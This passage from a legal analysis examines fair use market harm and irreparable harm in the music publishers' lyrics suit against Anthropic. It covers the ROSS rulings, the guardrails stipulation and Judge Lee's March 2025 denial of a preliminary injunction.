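RIAA and the other music groups supporting the publishers argue that a market for AI training licences counts. They say the circularity problem arises only when a market is theoretical, and that the training market now has named buyers and signed contracts. They read *Tresóna*, *Bill Graham* and similar cases as involving markets with no history of licensing. They add that Judge Chhabria assumed training is transformative without the inquiry into purpose that *Warhol* requires.

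The book and news groups object to rejecting a market because it is new. The Association of American Publishers calls such a rejection "equally circular", since owners would then lose every market that a new technology creates. The photocopying market in *Texaco* was new too. The association also says the training market was less developed during the *Bartz* and *Kadrey* litigation. This is true of music in particular, because every music deal in the table dates from after those rulings.

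This is a good answer to a judge who says that nobody buys training licences, but not to Judge Alsup, who assumed that people might buy them and still found that copyright owners weren't entitled to that market. The music groups also read the older cases too favourably to themselves. The owner in *Bill Graham* did license its images, and Tresóna's business was licensing music. In both cases, the courts did not count the lost fees as market harm because the uses were transformative.

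In *Kadrey*, Meta imagined an artist who copies books to make confetti, and argued that copyright gives authors no claim on such a use. Suppose that half of all confetti makers, nervous about lawsuits, start paying authors for permission. A real market would then exist, with buyers and a customary price, but it would be strange if those payments gave authors a right they had lacked before. The music groups call the example a strawman because confetti doesn't compete with books. They may be right, but showing that a use competes with books is different from showing that a licensing market exists, and it needs its own proof.

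The decided cases mostly fit a simple pattern.

| Case | Disputed use | Did the court find it transformative? | Did lost licence fees count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Texaco* (1994) | Photocopies of journal articles for researchers | No | Yes |
| *Bill Graham* (2006) | Small images of posters in a history book | Yes | No |
| *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018) | Searchable television clips | Somewhat | Yes |
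| *VHT v. Zillow* (2019) | Property photographs on a home design site | No | Yes |
| *Tresóna* (2020) | Part of a song in a school choir arrangement | Yes | No |
| *Bartz* and *Kadrey* (2025) | Training general-purpose language models | Yes | No |

*TVEyes* is the publishers' best case here. TVEyes recorded television broadcasts and let its clients search for clips and watch them. The Second Circuit thought the service somewhat transformative, but rejected fair use because TVEyes was depriving Fox of licensing revenue. A lost fee can therefore count against fair use even when the purpose is transformative, and *Warhol* has since made clear that transformation is a matter of degree.

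But TVEyes's clients watched Fox's own programmes, so the closest parallel in *Concord* is Claude giving a user the words to a song. *TVEyes* becomes a strong precedent for counting the training fee if Judge Lee treats training and outputs as one use, but her case looks more like *Bartz* if she considers training separately.

The training deals therefore show that some developers pay for licences, and roughly what sort of developer does. Whether Anthropic had to pay still depends on how transformative its training was. Judge Chhabria thought there was "no disputing" that training a language model is transformative. The publishers dispute this for lyrics, which they say Anthropic copied so that it could supply lyrics itself. If Judge Lee agrees with them, the training market should count, though by then they will already have won much of the argument under the first factor. Otherwise, more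 contracts with music generators shouldn't change the result.

### The ROSS Intelligence rulings

One court has counted the effect on a market for AI training data against a defendant. ROSS Intelligence, a legal research startup, trained a search tool using headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Headnotes are short summaries of points of law that editors add above a court's opinion. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas, sitting in Delaware, rejected ROSS's fair use defence. He found that ROSS's use harmed the market for legal research platforms, and held that its effect on a potential market for AI training data was enough even if Thomson Reuters had never trained a tool of its own. ROSS had the burden of proof and had not shown that no such market existed.

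That is very close to what the publishers want Judge Lee to say. But Judge Bibas had already found ROSS's use not transformative, because ROSS took the headnotes to help build a competitor to Westlaw. His ruling therefore belongs with *Texaco* and *VHT*, and does not support the idea that a training market overrides a transformative purpose.

The Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers Delaware, affirmed on 29 September 2026 in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. Writing for the court, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". In her summary of the holding, she rejected fair use because ROSS aspired to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. She did not cite a market for training data in that summary.

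Copyright lawyers disagree about the ruling's reach. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but that lawyers expected others to test its reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately. Madigan (2026), of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argued in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the ruling's fair use analysis should worry those defendants. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the decision as a disservice to fair use.

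Neither ROSS ruling binds Judge Lee, and the facts differ in ways that help each side. ROSS set out to replace Westlaw, while Anthropic built a general-purpose model for which lyrics were a tiny part of the training data. But ROSS's tool showed users judicial opinions, not Westlaw's headnotes, while Claude reproduced the publishers' lyrics. The comparison is therefore strongest for Claude as a source of lyrics and weak for training alone, where the publishers most need lost licence fees to count as market harm.

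## Is the loss of licences irreparable harm?

Judge Lee ruled on the publishers' claims about lost licences in March 2025, when she refused to stop Anthropic from training on their lyrics while the case ran.

### How two requests became one

In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2023), the publishers asked the court to make Anthropic put effective guardrails on its existing models, so that Claude would stop giving out their lyrics, and to bar Anthropic from copying their lyrics to train future models. Both requests covered the publishers' whole catalogues, not just the 500 songs then in the suit.

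Anthropic added more guardrails after the publishers sued. When the publishers renewed the motion in California in August 2024, they asked only that Anthropic keep its existing guardrails, though they considered them "far from perfect", according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). Anthropic took the smaller request as a concession that the guardrails worked. Judge Lee heard both sides for four hours on 25 November 2024 and strongly recommended that they settle this part of the motion, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains "already implemented Guardrails"* (2024). The parties settled it on 30 December.

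Judge Lee signed the agreed order, Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), on 2 January 2025. It requires Anthropic to keep its guardrails and apply similar ones to new models. Anthropic may change the guardrails as long as they don't become materially less effective. If the publishers find lyrics getting past the guardrails, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and explain in writing how it will fix the problem or state that it won't. The publishers can then go back to the judge.

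Universal described the deal as "effectively acknowledging the merits" of the claims about Claude's answers, in a statement quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music, Concord Music, ABKCO welcome court-approved 'guardrails' in Anthropic AI dispute*. That description is hard to reconcile with the agreement, which provides that nothing in it is an admission of liability, fault or wrongdoing by anyone.

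The agreement protected the publishers, but it also took away their best evidence for the rest of the motion, because it settled their request about Claude's answers. They now had to show that training alone, which no reader or licensee sees, was hurting them in a way that damages could not fix.

### The harm the publishers claimed

The publishers' economist, Professor Michael Smith, argued in a written declaration that including lyrics in Claude's answers lowers the lyrics' market value, reduces demand for licences and hinders negotiations with existing licensees.

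The publishers also argued that other AI developers might see no reason to pay for lyrics that Anthropic had used for free. They said that by the end of the case Anthropic's conduct would be "entrenched in the AI industry", and that the publishers' bargaining position would never recover. Of the licensing harms they claimed, this one seems closest to irreparable, because a judgment several years later might come too late to undo it.

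The publishers also claimed harm to their reputations and their relationships with songwriters. They said Claude used lyrics without naming the writers and in ways the writers would never have allowed. Music Business Worldwide's *Universal, Concord and ABKCO ask court for injunction to stop Anthropic AI* reports one example, a mash-up of "Candle in the Wind" and "Baby Got Back" to which Claude added parts of "Goodbye Yellow Brick Road" without being asked. A songwriter might well hold that against a publisher whose job is to control such uses, and the damage would be hard to price, but this complaint too was about Claude's answers.

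### Anthropic's answers

In its opposition to the motion, Anthropic (2024) criticised Smith's declaration for citing no data, studies or financial reports. It added that he did not, and could not, say that licence fees had fallen since Claude's release. This description comes from an opponent, but the publishers had every reason to produce a figure if they had one, and Judge Lee later found the same lack of evidence.

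Anthropic also argued that the publishers had not acted with urgency. Their agents were getting lyrics out of Claude by June 2023, but the publishers didn't tell Anthropic until they sued in October. They chose a court in Tennessee that turned out to have no jurisdiction over Anthropic, which cost them several more months. In Complete Music Update's *Using lyrics without permission has not caused any "irreparable harm"* (2024), Anthropic calls that delay "entirely of their own making".

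Anthropic's argument about the first delay seems weak, because a few months is not long to prepare a suit over 500 songs. Its better argument was that no other plaintiff in roughly two dozen similar cases had asked for a preliminary injunction over training. Those cases included suits by Universal's own record label against the music generators Suno and Udio.

Anthropic's most important argument was that any loss could be measured in money. Dawn Hall, in a declaration for Anthropic, said that "standard economic models" could do this, using the publishers' existing licences as a guide. Concord's own witness had described a "well-established market" for licensing lyrics to companies such as LyricFind and Musixmatch. Anthropic also cited *ABKCO Music v. Sagan* (2022), in which music publishers, including one of the plaintiffs here, had complained of damaged relationships with licensees and weaker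 bargaining power. The Second Circuit refused them an injunction because they could "be made whole with cash".

Anthropic said statutory damages would cover any harm that proved too hard to measure. A copyright owner can claim these damages, which fall within a range set by law, without proving its actual loss. The publishers were seeking $150,000 per infringement, or about $75 million if a court awarded that for each of the 499 songs.

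### The order of 25 March 2025

Judge Lee first objected to the proposed injunction's "enormous and seemingly ever-expanding scope". The law firm Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims* explains that the publishers had tried to narrow it by saying that Anthropic would not have to retrain existing models or withdraw them from sale. But they did not say how many songs it would cover. It might have reached hundreds of thousands, including songs they had not yet acquired, and Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which lyrics were covered. Judge Lee also doubted that she could protect songs the publishers had not shown they owned.

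A list of 499 titles would have answered much of this objection, but it would have protected very little of the publishers' catalogues, which may be why they did not settle for one.

She found that the reputational harm came largely from Claude's answers, which the January agreement had dealt with. The publishers claimed in their declarations that unlicensed training was damaging but did not explain how. She reasoned that losing control of a work could not by itself be irreparable harm, because every infringement involves some loss of control.

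She then considered harm in the display market and found no evidence that training Claude had reduced the fees paid by lyric sites, aggregators or other licensees. The publishers had not identified any deal they had lost or renegotiated on worse terms. Sookman quotes her as adding that existing licensees provide "entirely different services and do not compete with Claude".

That remark could weaken the publishers' position on fair use, since they argue that Claude does the same job as Google and Genius. But the judge was considering only training, on an early record, and the motion did not cover Claude's answers. Her remark therefore has little bearing on a version of Claude that gives people lyrics when they ask.

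The claim about training licences also failed for lack of detail. The publishers did not show how Anthropic's conduct had affected their talks with any other developer. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG's AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit* reports that the publishers' own evidence suggested the market for training licences had "grown over the course of this lawsuit rather than diminished". The judge reasoned that if other developers were buying licences, any harm in that market was "compensable".

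Finally, the judge objected that the publishers wanted her to define the training market before anyone had decided whether training needs a licence. She would not grant an injunction based on "legal rights (here, licensing rights) that have not yet been established".

A market for training licences can exist while the publishers' right to charge in it remains unproven, and these two points together make irreparable harm hard for the publishers to show. If training on lyrics is fair use, nobody owes them a fee. If it isn't, they can recover the fee as damages from Anthropic and pursue other developers who did the same. The only other loss would be a lasting fall in what developers will pay for licences, but a judgment against Anthropic would probably raise that price, because developers would then know they had to buy them.

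Judge Lee did not reach the merits and called it "an open question" whether training on copyrighted material is fair use. The publishers stressed this in their response and said the ruling rested on the "narrow grounds" that money could compensate them. That is accurate for much of the ruling, but it omits that she had found little evidence of harm.

### Proving a market makes the loss easier to price

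Evidence of an active licence market helps the publishers on fair use, but it weakened both their case for an injunction and their supporters' argument. Nine trade groups backed the injunction in RIAA's *Amicus Brief in Support of Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2024), arguing that Anthropic must license the works it uses "like its competitors do". They cited OpenAI's agreements with the Associated Press, News Corp and Shutterstock, among others. Each agreement made Anthropic look more like a company avoiding a normal business cost, but it also made the harm look more like unpaid licence fees, which damages could cover.

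The publishers could have argued that the market for training licences was too new and fragile for anyone to say what a licence was worth. That would have helped them show irreparable harm, but Anthropic would have cited the same argument in its fair use defence as proof that the market was hypothetical.

Anthropic's position has a milder version of the same problem. In the same brief, it argued both that licences make any loss easy to measure and that a working market for general-purpose training licences could not exist. These claims don't conflict for display licences, which have prices. But if Anthropic were right about the training market, a court would have no customary fee to award for training. Statutory damages mostly solve this problem for Anthropic because they don't depend on a market price.

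The publishers' choice hurts their case much less now than it did in 2025, because they do not need to show irreparable harm to defeat a fair use defence or win damages. On the 2026 motions, they can therefore present the licensing market as large and well organised. The problem will return only if they win and ask for another injunction.

### What a sum of money can miss

A court could easily price the loss in this invented example. Suppose 10 million lyric look-ups a year move from a licensed site to Claude. The site earns $4 in advertising for every 1,000 look-ups and pays half of that to publishers. It would lose $40,000 a year in advertising revenue, including $20,000 that would have gone to the publishers.

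Two of the three inputs would be in the site's accounts and its contract. The number of look-ups is harder to find, but on the day Judge Lee refused the injunction, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen ordered Anthropic to produce a statistically significant sample of prompts and answers from September 2023 to March 2024, covering periods before and after the publishers sued. Such a sample could show how often people asked for lyrics and how often they got them, but not where they would otherwise have looked.

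The $20,000 loss comes from Claude's answers, so it would not have helped the publishers on the training request. It may also be too low, because it counts only the readers who left. Suppose the site still has 500 million look-ups a year, which bring in $2 million in advertising, $1 million of which goes to publishers. At renewal, the site argues that lyrics are worth less now that chatbots give them away, and gets the publishers' share cut from 50% to 45%. The publishers lose another $100,000 a year, five times the original loss, and other sites may demand the same terms.

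Even so, an economist could estimate that loss. The publishers would have a stronger case for irreparable harm if the site closed, because nobody could be sure how long it would have lasted without Claude, and a damages award would not reopen it. They could lose up to $1 million a year, less whatever they earned from readers who moved to other licensed sites.

To prove a lasting fall in rates, the publishers would need contracts from before and after Claude's release, and preferably letters in which licensees blamed chatbots for a lower offer. They could also compare lyric websites with streaming apps. Someone reading along while a song plays has little reason to switch to a chatbot, so if rates fell for websites but held steady for apps, chatbots would be a plausible cause. The publishers would still have to separate Claude's effect from the effects of other chatbots and Musixmatch's exclusive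 deal. To show that a licensee might fail, they would need its accounts and evidence that the loss of readers, rather than debt or bad management, had endangered it.

The most useful witness on the loss of training licences would be an AI developer who broke off talks or lowered an offer because Anthropic had paid nothing. Judge Lee had no such evidence in March 2025.

### If the publishers win

Even if the publishers proved infringement, they would not automatically get a permanent injunction. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), they would also have to show that they had suffered irreparable injury, that damages were inadequate, that the balance of hardships favoured them, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest.

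Some of the objections from 2025 would no longer apply after a final ruling against fair use. The ruling would establish the right to charge for training, and the publishers could list the songs whose ownership they had proved. They could also argue that damages only compensate for past copying, and that they should not have to sue again each time Anthropic trains a model. The guardrails agreement resolved only part of a request for interim relief, so they would probably want a permanent order covering Claude's answers as well.

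The publishers would still have to explain why money could not compensate them for the loss of licences, which they sell every day. If Judge Lee awarded damages but refused the injunction, Anthropic would still have good reason to buy a licence or leave the lyrics out, because training on them again would invite another suit and probably larger damages.
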